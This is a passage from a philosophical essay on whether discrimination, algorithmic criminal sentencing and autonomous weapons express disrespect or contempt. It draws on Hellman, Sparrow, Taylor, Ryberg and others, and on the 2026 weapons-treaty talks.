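Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and he gives extra weight to harm to people who are badly off or deserving. He counts stigma and lost opportunities as harms, so he can readily condemn segregation. A defender of his view could say that the shorts belonged to a system that ruined millions of lives, and that they seem so objectionable partly because we know about the rest of that system. Hellman replies that the few people who remain untouched by such practices still have cause for complaint. Her reply is convincing about Parks's dignity, but Parks was also arrested, and segregation on the buses harmed other passengers.

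Someone can believe in expressive wrongs without denying that harm matters. Thomsen, discussing a neighbouring view, points out that its most defensible version claims only that harm isn't all that matters. A single convincing case of wrongful but harmless discrimination would be enough to show this. But Thomsen argues that we can explain our reactions to the alleged cases without appealing to disrespect. Koppelman's King Rex, whose victims lose neither money nor self-esteem, is probably the hardest case for him to explain this way.

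Other philosophers agree with Hellman that disrespect is the problem but locate it in the person who discriminates. According to Benjamin Eidelson, discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests a failure to give people the respect due to them as persons. Failing to recognise someone's standing is enough, even without hatred or a belief that they are inferior. Thomsen shows why such a belief alone doesn't make discrimination disrespectful. He imagines two people who discriminate in exactly the same way for statistical reasons. One of them believes the group has lower moral status, but the belief has no effect on what he does. It would be strange to say that only his act was disrespectful. Eidelson can accept this, since he cares about the weight that people's interests receive in the decision.

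Reinhardt thinks machines are a reason to prefer Hellman's approach. A program has no intentions, and it can combine harmless-looking data into a demeaning pattern that none of its developers foresaw. The people it sorts may never find out, and so may never feel insulted. A defender of Eidelson's view can reply that, as with the wristbands, the pattern is an innocent accident until somebody could reasonably have noticed it. The two views therefore disagree mainly about the period before anyone could have known.

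### Machines for some people

Imagine a county where a judge sentences defendants who hire their own lawyers, and software sentences those who rely on a public defender. Under both methods, everyone gets the sentence a good judge would have given. Poor defendants in this county have long had rushed hearings and overworked lawyers, and people there think the court gives a judge's attention to those who matter.

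On Hellman's account, the arrangement demeans the poor defendants because it expresses that their cases don't deserve a judge's time, and the body expressing this can send them to prison. The software's accuracy is no defence, just as the comfort of the shorts was no defence. It also doesn't matter whether the county's officials look down on the poor or just had a budget to meet.

A different division of labour between software and judges might demean no one, as in the school bus example. If the county used software for parking fines and judges for robberies, drivers would have no reason to feel demeaned. They are not a low-status group, and any of them would get a judge if charged with robbery.

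The human judge can also be the inferior option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports a study in which judges could override bail recommendations based on risk scores, and imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Suppose that people in the county learned of such findings and came to trust the software more than the judges. If officials then reserved the software for defendants with their own lawyers, they would demean the defendants they left to the judges. In both versions, officials demean people by giving them, because of their low status, the treatment their society regards as second-rate. The county could fix this by giving everyone a judge or by giving everyone the software.

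Few institutions would announce that they were sorting people by wealth, but a rule that doesn't mention wealth can still favour richer people. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a retailer's website that offered lower prices in certain postcodes, which were wealthier on average, because its algorithm lowered prices wherever a competitor had a shop nearby. A health service might similarly install triage software wherever it can't recruit enough specialists, and find that nearly all the patients affected are poor. This policy is harder to read as an insult than the county's rule. But if the managers never asked who would get a doctor and who wouldn't, the patients could complain that nobody had considered their interests.

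Comparisons are especially difficult in war. An air force may use autonomous weapons only against foreigners because it only bombs foreigners. To show that the country values foreigners less, a critic needs a similar situation involving its own people, such as a siege in the capital where the government would use human marksmen. Even then, the different choice might be due to the danger to troops or the number of bystanders. The charge of insult is much stronger if officials reject the weapon at home as too degrading or too unreliable but keep using it abroad.

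### Machines for everyone

If software sentences every defendant in the country, it is less clear whom the courts are demeaning. To demean people is to express that they are worth less than others, and when everyone is treated the same way, there seem to be no others to compare them with. Universal treatment can even be a sign of equality. At airports, everyone's bags go through the scanner, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon, and many people would think it unfair to let respectable-looking travellers skip it. A convicted robber might likewise be glad that a banker's son can't get a lighter sentence by charming a judge.

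A rule that applies to everyone in theory may affect only some people in practice. If the courts mostly sentence the poor, legislators who replace judges with software are choosing a procedure they don't expect to face. The government may also keep human officials for other decisions. A planning officer might visit a homeowner who wants to build a conservatory, while a program decides the sentence of a defendant facing ten years in prison. The defendant could fairly conclude that her government takes more trouble over homeowners than over people like her.

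The program itself might also treat groups unequally. *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises Babic and Johnson King's (2025) argument that fairness requires caring equally about the groups that an algorithm scores. They look for evidence of unequal care in the ratio of false positives, such as people wrongly predicted to reoffend, to false negatives, such as reoffenders the program misses. If a program wrongly flags many people in one group to avoid missing a few reoffenders, but does not do so in another group, its designers may care less about the members of the first group who would not have reoffended.

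The ratio of wrong flags to misses can be misleading, though, because it also depends on how common reoffending is. Suppose a program catches 80 per cent of future reoffenders in each of two groups and wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else. In a group of 100 people, 50 of whom would reoffend, it wrongly flags 10 and misses 10. In another group of 100, 20 of whom would reoffend, it wrongly flags 16 and misses 4. The ratio is one to one in the first group and four to one in the second, although the program has the same error rates for both. *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Hellman's view that a difference in these ratios suggests unfairness but doesn't prove it.

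None of these complaints applies to a program that treats all groups alike in a country where anyone might end up in court, so a critic of such a program needs a non-comparative objection. Hellman (2016), in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, explains that whether a complaint is comparative depends on how we establish that the treatment was wrong, not on how the victim phrases it. For example, if binding guidelines set five years for an offence, a judge who gives someone seven has wronged him whatever other offenders got, even if the legislature introduced the guidelines to make sentences more equal. Similarly, the robber might first notice that she has been wronged when she hears that someone else got a judge, but her complaint could be that she had a right to a judge all along.

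Reinhardt favours a non-comparative account of demeaning and says that the shorts would have demeaned Black prisoners even if white prisoners had not had long trousers. That is plausible, but the prisoners would still have contrasted with the men outside, who didn't dress as boys. If every man in South Africa had worn shorts, they would not have symbolised boyhood. Symbolic insults seem to need such a contrast. If courts everywhere used software to sentence everybody, being sentenced by it might express no more about a person than having an X-ray does.

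People can be neglected even if nobody else is treated better. A landlord who lets damp spread through all his flats disregards every one of his tenants. Hellman sums up the message of demeaning acts as "who cares about you, you're nobody", and a government could express that to all its citizens. This wouldn't be demeaning in her sense, because it wouldn't rank anyone below anyone else, but it could still be an expressive wrong.

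If software sentences everyone, a critic has to show two things, as with a friend's failure to greet you. The first is that people facing prison have a right to a human decision, however the state treats others. The second is that denying them one expresses that they matter too little. *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Eggert (2025) supports the right by observing that machines are not bound by moral duties and can't appreciate the moral side of what they do. Susienka's argument about moral weight also supports the right.

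It is hard to show that sentencing software expresses contempt for people if their country chose it with care. Suppose that citizens voted for it after a long public inquiry into wrongful sentences, knowing that it might one day sentence them or their children. The critic would have to say that they had shown contempt for themselves. People can think too little of themselves, but a long inquiry into how to avoid wrongful sentences suggests that these citizens did not.

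## Does killing with autonomous weapons express contempt for the people killed?

Citizens who vote for sentencing software know that it may sentence them. The gunner on the hilltop had no such say, and the ministry that bought the weapon expected to use it only on other people. This makes a charge of contempt more believable in war than in court. But enemies never get a say in the weapons used against them, so the charge needs an argument that doesn't condemn every weapon. Sparrow offers one that he means to hold even if robots can reliably identify lawful targets.

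### Nagel's requirement

The argument begins with Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), which holds that the rules of fighting rest on absolute moral requirements and not on a calculation of results. As Sparrow quotes him, Nagel thinks that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". The act should show an attitude towards him and not just towards the situation, and he should be able to recognise that attitude and see that it is directed at him.

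A pilot who kills the gunner because he is shelling the town can meet this requirement. The attack responds to what the gunner is doing, and he would understand why it came if he had a moment to think. Suppose the pilot instead bombed the gunner's house and killed his parents so that he would leave the hilltop to bury them. The attack would not be a response to anything the parents had done, and the pilot would be using their deaths to change the situation on the hill.

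Nagel's requirement has to allow that one person can kill another respectfully, strange as that may seem, if it is to regulate war and not forbid it. Sparrow explains that when soldiers ask whether someone is a combatant, they accept that he might have a right not to be attacked. This acknowledges his humanity, even if they then shoot him.

His argument then runs as follows:

1. Even in war, people who attack others must relate to them as persons, in the way that Nagel describes.
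2. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, either the weapon is the killer or it is the means by which an officer kills.
3. If the weapon is the killer, no person decides that the victim should die, so the required relation is missing.
4. If the officer is the killer, the relation can exist, just as it can between a missile officer and the people his missile hits.
5. However, what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared social understandings, and by our present understandings, sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect.
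6. Either way, then, using the weapon fails to respect the person it kills, and this is reason enough for states to ban it.

### If the robot is the killer

The missing relation, like a missing greeting, wrongs the gunner only if someone owed it to him. Robots owe nothing to anyone, so his complaint must be against whoever launched, bought or built the weapon. This half of the argument therefore works only if the machine has enough agency to come between the officer and the gunner, but too little to acknowledge the gunner's humanity itself.

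Sparrow gives two reasons for taking such a machine seriously. On his definition, an autonomous weapon is complex enough that even when it works perfectly, it is somewhat uncertain whom it will attack and why. Its advocates also praise it for making complicated decisions without an operator, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is only a tool. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, quote his later claim that the robot's agency would make it implausible to say that the person who launched it had killed anyone. They answer that only a full moral agent could separate that person from the victim so completely, and such an agent could itself acknowledge the victim's humanity.

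Their answer seems right about who does the killing. A farmer who trains a dog to attack strangers and lets it loose on a footpath is to blame if it kills a walker, even though the dog has desires and makes choices of a kind. But the farmer may never have thought about the walker, and someone can be to blame for a death without having had any attitude toward the person who died. So the officer may be fully responsible for the gunner's death, and Nagel's relation may still be missing.

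When an officer launches an autonomous weapon, he doesn't know whom it will kill, and nothing has yet settled the question. Sparrow doubts that this rules out a relation of respect, and an example from civilian life supports him. Suppose a woman leaves her house to whichever of her nieces nurses her through her last illness. When she signs the will, there is no fact yet about which niece that will be. The gift still expresses gratitude to the niece who eventually gets the house, and she can recognise that it is directed at her. In the same way, an officer who orders an attack on whoever is shelling the town has an attitude to the gunner.

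It's also possible that Nagel was more concerned with the victim than with the attacker. Skerker and colleagues read him as asking why someone becomes a target. On this reading, targeting a man respects him if it is a response to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and disrespects him if it is a response to his ethnicity or merely to his presence in an area. A sophisticated autonomous weapon could follow that distinction, and would then meet the requirement on the hilltop as well as the pilot does.

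Sparrow doesn't rest his case on the robot's agency either. He suspects that the argument from agency assumes a richer kind of autonomy than his own definition does. He also thinks that at least some of the weapons then in military laboratories would have no agency at all, so when one of them kills someone, the killer is the person who sent it.

### Vermin and corpses

If the officer is the killer, he does stand in a relation to the gunner, and the objection becomes that this relation is disrespectful. Sparrow writes that making people liable to death by robot treats them "like vermin".

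Defenders point out that the same Hellfire missile could come from a crewed helicopter. He replies that anyone who says the officer kills by means of the robot has to count the robot as part of the means, even though soldiers usually call the aircraft a platform and the missile the weapon. The officer chose to launch a robot, and that choice can be disrespectful even if the missile is ordinary.

Sparrow uses the treatment of the dead to explain how a choice of means can be disrespectful. Nagel had accepted that the requirements of respect are partly conventional, and what counts as mutilating a corpse is an example. An army that burns the enemy's dead might be honouring them by its own customs but desecrating them by the enemy's. Yet the belief that we must treat even enemy corpses with respect is much more stable than any list of forbidden acts. Sparrow thinks that, similarly, the duty to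 respect our enemies is fixed, while shared understandings help determine which weapons and ways of killing violate it.

The analogy with mutilating corpses is good evidence that the rules of war can forbid something painless, and that a rule can matter a great deal even if its content is conventional. It is weaker evidence that someone who uses a weapon for a good reason can be showing contempt. Soldiers who mutilate corpses usually do it out of hatred or to humiliate the other side. A pathologist may make deeper cuts, but people don't consider an autopsy mutilation because its purpose is different.

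A practical purpose isn't always an excuse, though. If army engineers ran out of gravel and filled a hole in the road with enemy dead, they would have a sensible aim and no hatred, but most people would be horrified that they had treated the bodies as rubble. A commander who sends a robot to spare bystanders could resemble the pathologist or the engineers. Which one depends on whether he has disregarded something he owed the gunner, and the analogy with corpses can't settle that.

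The comparison with vermin is more informative, because we know how people kill vermin. A householder sets a trap and leaves it, without caring which rat it catches or whether that rat has ever been in his kitchen. Using a weapon programmed to kill every person who enters a valley would treat people in much the same way. The weapon on the hilltop is different because it attacks the gunner for firing on a town, and we can suppose that it would hold its fire if he raised his hands, whereas people who kill rats give them no chance to surrender.

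Real weapons may be closer to the trap. Sparrow argues that machines will find it very hard to recognise people who have surrendered or can no longer fight. An unconscious soldier can look like one lying in ambush. A warship whose whole crew is working to keep it afloat may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fire. He mentions a proposal that soldiers who surrender should carry beacons that robots can detect, but a beacon can't protect a soldier who passes out before switching it on. An army that fields a weapon without caring whether it can spare such people shows contempt for them, just as it would if it ordered human troops to take no prisoners.

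Sparrow claims that people see all autonomous weapons as disrespectful. His evidence is a survey that found strong hostility to the weapons, which he thinks is best explained by this belief. Skerker and colleagues reply that such findings need critical assessment before anyone treats them as decisive. People might oppose the weapons only because they expect them to malfunction.

Sparrow concedes that his case is "(much) weaker" than critics of these weapons might prefer, because it depends on convention. Revulsion at the weapons could fade as they become familiar, as it did with artillery and submarines, and the argument would then no longer hold. But he suspects that outrage is more likely to grow.

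He still wants a treaty to class these weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, and says that a successful ban would recognise truths about them that existed before it. This is consistent with his concession if he means only that the shared understanding behind the disrespect existed before the treaty. But then the weapons are "evil in themselves" only in an unusual sense, because they would stop being evil if people stopped seeing them that way.

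### Missiles and mines

The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in the same journal later in 2016. They called the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They argued that if the fault of autonomous weapons is that they convey no respect, or convey disrespect, accepted weapons have the same fault, and there is no moral difference between the two. They also thought using robots could be consistent with respect if it killed fewer civilians.

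Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. But people who use older weapons often don't know these things either.

| Weapon | What a person settles | What remains open | Can it spare someone who surrenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Who the target is, and when to fire | Very little | Yes, until the soldier fires |
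| Cruise missile fired at coordinates | The place and the time | Who is there | Only if someone can divert it |
| Mine | The place | Who sets it off, and when | No |
| Autonomous weapon | The kind of target and the area to search | Who dies, where and when | Only if it can recognise surrender |

An autonomous weapon leaves more undecided than a missile does. Unlike a mine, it may also be able to adjust to what its victim is doing.

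Sparrow drew much of this comparison himself before anyone replied to him. Besides the missile officer, he discussed mines, which kill whoever triggers them. He thought that if respect is possible with these weapons, it isn't clear why it should be impossible with a robot. He also warned that the comparison could make people think worse of the older weapons. Many already feel uneasy about killing strangers from a great distance, and the Ottawa treaty prohibits the stockpiling and use of anti-personnel mines. Someone who thinks robots are like mines could therefore want to ban both.

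*Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), a rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, considers why any weapon should count as evil in itself. The usual explanation is that some weapons can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but an army can protect a base with anti-personnel mines in a marked area, fenced to keep civilians out. Another explanation is that some weapons cause disproportionate suffering. The paper presents this as more persuasive, but argues that it weakens once we look honestly at the suffering that permitted weapons cause.

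Skerker and colleagues argue that we condemn some weapons because of the suffering they cause. They say that poison gas, napalm and flamethrowers are cruel to the people they hit, while autonomous weapons need not be. However, Sparrow points out that the laws of war let soldiers use weapons that leave people to die of burns or bleed to death. Suffering alone therefore seems unable to explain which weapons we condemn. But the rest of the explanation needn't be about respect, since states may also find it easier to give up weapons they don't much need.

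The reply from Jenkins and Purves works well against the claim that the robot breaks the relation between killer and victim. If a missile officer can respect people he knows nothing about, an officer who launches a robot can too. The reply works less well against the claim about social meaning, because similar things can have different meanings, as shorts and trousers did on Robben Island. People could understand robots as an insult and missiles as ordinary war.

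The reply still gives a reason to doubt that understanding. As Anderson and Pildes argued about office compliments, a society can misread its own practices. If people accept missiles but can't say why robots are worse, they may just be reacting to something unfamiliar. Sparrow could answer that customs of respect don't need a deeper justification, just as nobody has to explain why we shake hands instead of touching elbows. But that is easier to accept about greetings than about which weapons an army may use.

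### A contract between soldiers

Purves and Jenkins later joined Michael Skerker, who works on military ethics, in defending a difference between robots and missiles after all. They start from the doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, which gives soldiers on both sides of a war the same permission to attack one another. On their account, the pilot doesn't wrong the gunner by killing him because people who enlist take on a role in a system that benefits both sides. We can model them as waiving their right not to be attacked, but only for enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gaining permission to attack those soldiers in return. The gunner hasn't waived this right for everyone, so a civilian who shot him could still wrong him.

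Skerker and colleagues argue that people can cede a right like this only to someone capable of having duties, which takes more than obeying rules. A child who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet morally mature. A mature agent appreciates the value of human life, which we come to understand by caring about our own projects and knowing that we will die. A machine has no projects and no fear of death, so the gunner can't have ceded anything to it. The officer can't hand over his own permission either, just as an accountant who may read a client's financial records may not send them to another firm.

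On this view, the officer breaks the agreement when he sends a robot, and the gunner can reasonably resent him for it. The gunner could also resent an army that attacked with trained dogs or children. The missile officer doesn't wrong the gunner in this way, because the officer chooses the target himself and can grapple with the seriousness of killing, however far away he is. This difference between the weapons doesn't depend on whether people find robots repulsive. But the account aims to put that repulsion into precise terms, not to persuade readers who reject the moral equality of combatants.

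People can permit the use of a machine without giving permission to the machine itself. A patient who agrees to laser eye surgery gives permission to the surgeon, and that permission covers the computer that steers the laser. The agreement between soldiers might similarly allow officers to use autonomous weapons. In reply, Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple autonomous weapon is only the officer's means of killing, but they argue that a sophisticated one has an intermediate kind of agency, so the officer who deploys it doesn't count as targeting the people it selects.

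Their position therefore has the odd result that a robot that checked whether the gunner was trying to surrender would wrong him by killing him without permission, but a cruder one that fired at anything warm would not, though it might break other rules of war. He would surely prefer to face the robot that checked. The terms that soldiers can accept are supposed to balance military advantage against suffering, and a soldier who may one day lie wounded has good reason to accept a weapon that is more likely to spare him.

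Even if the officer breaks the agreement, he doesn't necessarily show contempt. Skerker and colleagues think that officers who deploy these weapons fail to see their enemies as moral equals worthy of a reciprocal relationship. But two countries could agree that each may use autonomous weapons against the other's soldiers, under strict rules about surrender. An officer who followed those rules might be wrong about what soldiers can consent to, but he would be treating the enemy as a partner in an agreement rather than as vermin.

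The remaining difference is that a missile officer has judged that an attack on this particular place is justified, while an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has judged only that people of a certain kind are lawful targets and leaves the machine to identify them. Whether that is insulting depends on the reason for it, as it did for the three countries that bought the same weapon. So killing with autonomous weapons can express contempt. For Sparrow's argument to show that it necessarily does, the public meaning he describes must exist and be enough to condemn a weapon whatever the officer's reasons.

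### The weapons talks of 2026

Sparrow wrote in support of a campaign for an international ban. Governments have discussed a ban for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews). On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted its final report on autonomous weapons by consensus (United Nations transcript). The report set out elements for a possible instrument but left the instrument's legal status open. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, reported that by August over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

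The treaty's members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called on them to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Decisions need consensus among all 128 parties, so a few objectors were enough to prevent a deal on a treaty.

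Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that one was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

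A government can vote for negotiations without accepting any particular moral argument, so these numbers don't show how many states object to the weapons on grounds of dignity. Organisations mostly gave other reasons around the conference. Human Rights Watch and its partners spoke of profound ethical concerns, but the risks they listed were unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. Anews reports that the UN human rights office worried about accountability, about whether machines could make complex legal assessments, and about criminals and armed groups getting hold of the weapons. The Red Cross stressed how hard it is to predict and limit the weapons' effects. These objections are serious, but a sufficiently reliable weapon with a clearly accountable commander would avoid many of them, as Rosert and Sauer warned.

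There may be a legal reason for this emphasis. Anews describes the convention as an attempt to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The expressive objection involves neither claim, so campaigners who want to rely on it would need a different legal basis. Sparrow suggests the Martens clause of the Hague Convention, which appeals to the dictates of the public conscience. The clause suits his argument because both depend on what people in general find intolerable.

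One of the campaigners' demands looks like a demand for dignity. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the Red Cross wants to ban those that directly target humans. Both would only restrict many other autonomous weapons. Such a ban would apply however accurate the weapons became. But there is also a practical case for it, because tanks and warships are much easier for a machine to identify than human fighters are.

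The practical case may explain the rule better. A weapon allowed to hunt tanks will kill the people inside them, and one allowed to attack a gun on a hilltop will probably kill the gunner. If sending a robot to kill a man is contemptuous, it's hard to see why it should be less so when the robot is aiming at the gun beside him. It might even be worse on Nagel's requirement, since the attack would respond to the gun and treat the gunner as part of the situation.

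## Can a court condemn an offender if an algorithm chose the sentence?

An army can kill the gunner without having anything to tell him, but many philosophers think that a court sending the robber to prison should condemn what she did. To condemn it is to express, on the community's behalf, that it was wrong and how wrong it was. If a program chose her six-year sentence and a clerk entered it, it isn't clear that anybody has condemned her.

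### Punishments and penalties

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg drew attention to this side of punishment in a 1965 essay, *The Expressive Function of Punishment*, which asked how a punishment differs from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. *Punishment as Language* (Primoratz, 1989) quotes his view that punishment is "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". The attitudes may belong to the authority that punishes or to the people in whose name it acts. A woman's neighbours won't think worse of her for paying a parking fine, but they probably will if she goes to prison for theft. Severity can't fully explain the difference between punishments and penalties, since a large tax surcharge may cost someone more than a small criminal fine.

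Feinberg used the distinction to make sense of strict liability, which holds people liable even when they weren't at fault. Pomona College's course notes, *The Expressive Theory*, explain that the law tolerates strict liability for offences that carry fines but not for those that carry prison. We can fine a shopkeeper who unknowingly sold spoiled milk, but it would be unfair to condemn him.

Condemnation has to come in degrees. Isaac Taylor points out in *Justice by Algorithm* (2023) that if a racist serial killer got the same sentence as someone who stole a packet of cigarettes, the state would seem not to take the killer's victims seriously. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that punishing an offender is a way of telling them "this is how wrong what you did was".

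In our society, courts express how strongly they condemn an offender mainly through the length of the prison term. *Punishing to Send a Message* (Ryu and Sewell, 2025) describes two judges who give equal terms to equally guilty defendants. One judge used to be a prison guard and intends all the hardships of prison life. The other, a former bankruptcy lawyer, intends only to restrict the defendant's movements. The judges intend different amounts of hardship, but they express the same condemnation because people judge it by the number of years. Similarly, a court doesn't condemn a claustrophobic man more strongly than another prisoner serving the same term just because he suffers more in a cell.

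### Hurd's doubts and a recent defence

Expressivism about punishment is the theory that punishment is justified by the message it expresses. Hurd (2005), in *Expressing Doubts About Expressivism*, and Ryu and Sewell read Feinberg as explaining only what punishment is, but Taylor reads him as also justifying it. Hurd criticises later writers who think that a crime has a "social meaning", for example that the victim doesn't matter, and that punishment contradicts it. On that view, a court would have to know what a crime meant to choose the right punishment.

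Hurd can't find anything that would determine what a crime means. The offender's intention can't, because most murderers want to kill and aren't trying to communicate anything. The audience's beliefs can't either, since a gang may admire a killing that the victim's neighbours take as an insult. Conventions are often ambiguous (a man who pulls out a chair for a woman might be honouring or patronising her), and there are hardly any about the meaning of mail fraud. When Hurd tried to state the message of particular crimes, she kept arriving at "disrespect for the victim". If rape and petty theft both mean that, she argues, they would deserve the same punishment.

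That doesn't quite follow, because a rapist shows far more disrespect than a petty thief. Hurd is right that somebody still has to decide how much more, and that the meaning of the crimes doesn't determine a number of years. But sentences are easier to interpret than crimes. Courts choose them from a familiar scale, so people can tell that a six-year sentence condemns a robbery more strongly than a two-year one, even if they have no idea what a robbery expresses.

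Her other objection is harder to answer. If the point of punishment is to express condemnation, the state could stage a convicted rapist's imprisonment and give him a new identity in a faraway place. The condemnation would still reach the public, and nobody would have to suffer. Expressivists need to explain what would be wrong with this apart from the risk of discovery. They could say that the state would only be pretending to condemn him, but then they have to accept that condemnation requires more than convincing the public.

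Ryu and Sewell defend expressivism by asking what reason a judge has to punish a particular person. Suppose Ava hires a hit man. If the state let her off and made clear that this was a rare exception, the crime rate would hardly change, so deterrence gives the judge little reason to punish her, but what she did still calls for condemnation. Their theory also explains why it is worse to punish the innocent than the guilty, since punishing an innocent man falsely represents him as a wrongdoer.

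They then have to explain why the state should express its condemnation through prison and not just in words. Ryu and Sewell compare prison to a peacock's tail, which is credible evidence of health because a sick bird couldn't carry it. Imprisonment is expensive, and a state that locks people up takes on duties to try them fairly and look after them, and risks doing something terribly wrong. By accepting these burdens, it shows that it takes the crime seriously. The theory is incomplete, and Ryu and Sewell admit that they have no ready answer to exactly what punishment expresses. The theory might also give a state some reason to keep its judges, since a judge's time is one of the burdens, though a small one compared with six years of prison.

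### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

Taylor thinks it is valuable for a court to condemn the offender when it chooses the sentence, even if expressivism is false and something else justifies punishment. To find out whether an algorithm would prevent this, he imagines two judges. Judge Judy considers everything relevant to a case and decides for herself. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR and always imposes the sentence it recommends. The program performs exactly as well as Judy does.

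According to Taylor, Joe's sentences carry no condemnation, which has to be public and come from someone in a position to condemn. Joe announces his sentences in open court, but he hasn't formed a view about how bad each crime was. Judy, by contrast, might give a robber the maximum because he terrified a child. If Joe gives one robber six years and another three, the difference doesn't reflect anything he thinks about the robberies.

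This complaint differs from the responsibility objection, that there may be nobody to blame for a mistake. Taylor distinguishes being accountable for a decision, meaning open to praise or blame for it, from being its author. Suppose ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected. If Joe wasn't prejudiced himself, the biased sentences wouldn't reflect his values. We could ask him why he relies on the program, but it would make no sense to ask him why this robber got six years.

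Taylor leaves open the possibility of courts using algorithms. They could require judges to treat the program's output as advice and make up their own minds. But the judges would need to understand how the program reached its recommendation, and the program may be too complex to follow or, like COMPAS, a trade secret. Even judges who understood the program might defer to it, because people tend to trust automated recommendations too much.

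The people who design the program could also be the ones who condemn the offender. Taylor borrows this idea from debates about autonomous weapons, in which some writers think that humans can exercise control while developing a weapon as well as while using it. If programmers write a program that predictably gives armed robbers sentences twice as long as those it gives burglars, they implicitly condemn armed robbery more strongly. However, a programmer at a private company has no standing to condemn anyone on the public's behalf. A shopkeeper whom an armed robber threatened won't feel that her community is taking her rights seriously just because a programmer disapproves of robbery.

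Taylor therefore proposes a principle of meaningful public control, under which "public agents must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions". Public agents are people who act for the political community. They include judges, but could equally be members of a government agency that designs a sentencing program.

The principle limits how a state may build the program. If the program learns its own rules from data, nobody has written them, and officials would need to be able to explain its recommendations before its sentences could count as their own. A private company could write the code, but the government would have to specify the task so strictly that the company's values and financial interests didn't shape the sentences. Otherwise, the government should develop the program itself. Taylor argues that if the program only happened to reflect widely held views about crime, citizens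 might be responsible for its results, and so have to pay compensation for its mistakes, without the decisions being theirs.

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, proposes a similar design for a different reason. He thinks automated sentencing is permissible in principle but warns against training a program on past cases, because courts have tended to punish too harshly. He would instead have programmers write the rules by hand from a theory of just sentencing. Officials who adopted such rules would know what they were condemning and how strongly. Thomsen adds that prosecutors would still choose the charge and judges decide whether there were mitigating circumstances, so even an automated sentence would depend partly on human judgments about the crime.

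### Ryberg's reply

Jesper Ryberg, a Danish philosopher, replied to Taylor in the same journal in 2024. He doubts that a court needs to condemn the offender when it chooses the sentence, since the conviction may already have done so and the punishment may do so later. A retributivist who thinks an offender deserves the condemnation conveyed by two years in prison should be satisfied once the offender has served them. A consequentialist would want evidence that condemnation at sentencing does some additional good, and would have to weigh it against the chance of quicker, cheaper and more consistent sentencing.

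Taylor can answer that a conviction doesn't settle how wrong the act was. Two people convicted of armed robbery may have done very different things, such as waving an unloaded gun at a guard and holding a knife to a child's throat. Their punishments do differ in length, but confinement alone doesn't condemn anyone, since people in quarantine are confined too. Two years in prison express a degree of condemnation only if somebody chose two years as a response to the crime. Taylor's answer to the consequentialist is weaker. He argues that condemnation at sentencing is valuable but doesn't estimate how valuable, so a large enough gain in fairness could outweigh it.

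Ryberg also points out that judges often lack the negative attitude that condemnation seems to require. They deal with petty thefts without much emotion and sometimes pity the people they sentence, but we don't normally think this means they have failed to condemn the offenders. This objection would be decisive if the attitude had to be a feeling, but a judge who pities a thief can still conclude that the theft was serious. Taylor's complaint is that Joe hasn't reached any conclusion about how serious the crime was.

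Ryberg doubts that this is necessary either. In some places the law fixes the fine for minor shoplifting, and a judge who imposes it seems to condemn the shoplifter although she had no say in the amount. Many American judges have opposed "three strikes" laws, which require long sentences for repeat offenders, but it would be strange to say they didn't condemn the people they sentenced under those laws. These examples count against the claim that the judge has to choose the sentence, but they are compatible with meaningful public control, because legislators chose the punishments and have the standing to condemn. A judge could announce ProTRACTOR's sentences in the same way if a public agency had decided how it should work.

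Ryberg also argues that Joe can disapprove of the crime without having chosen the term. Joe learned at trial what the robber did, and he can tell her it was wrong. That seems correct, so Taylor goes too far in claiming that Joe's sentencing isn't condemnatory at all. But the six years still don't express how strongly Joe condemns the robbery, since he would have read out three years just as sternly. He could ask himself whether six years was right before announcing it, but then he would be using his own judgment, which Joe in the example doesn't do.

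Ryberg's most persuasive example is a president who apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated and offers them compensation. The amount is hard to work out, so the government leaves it to an algorithm. Surely this doesn't spoil the apology. Taylor could reply that compensation mainly measures other things, such as lost wages, whereas a court uses the length of a sentence to express how strongly it condemns the offender. Still, Ryberg accepts that an offer of ten dollars would make the apology look insincere, so the amount does affect the message. Suppose the president opened an envelope on stage and read out whatever figure the program had printed. The victims could believe that he was sorry, but they couldn't learn from the figure how seriously he took the wrong.

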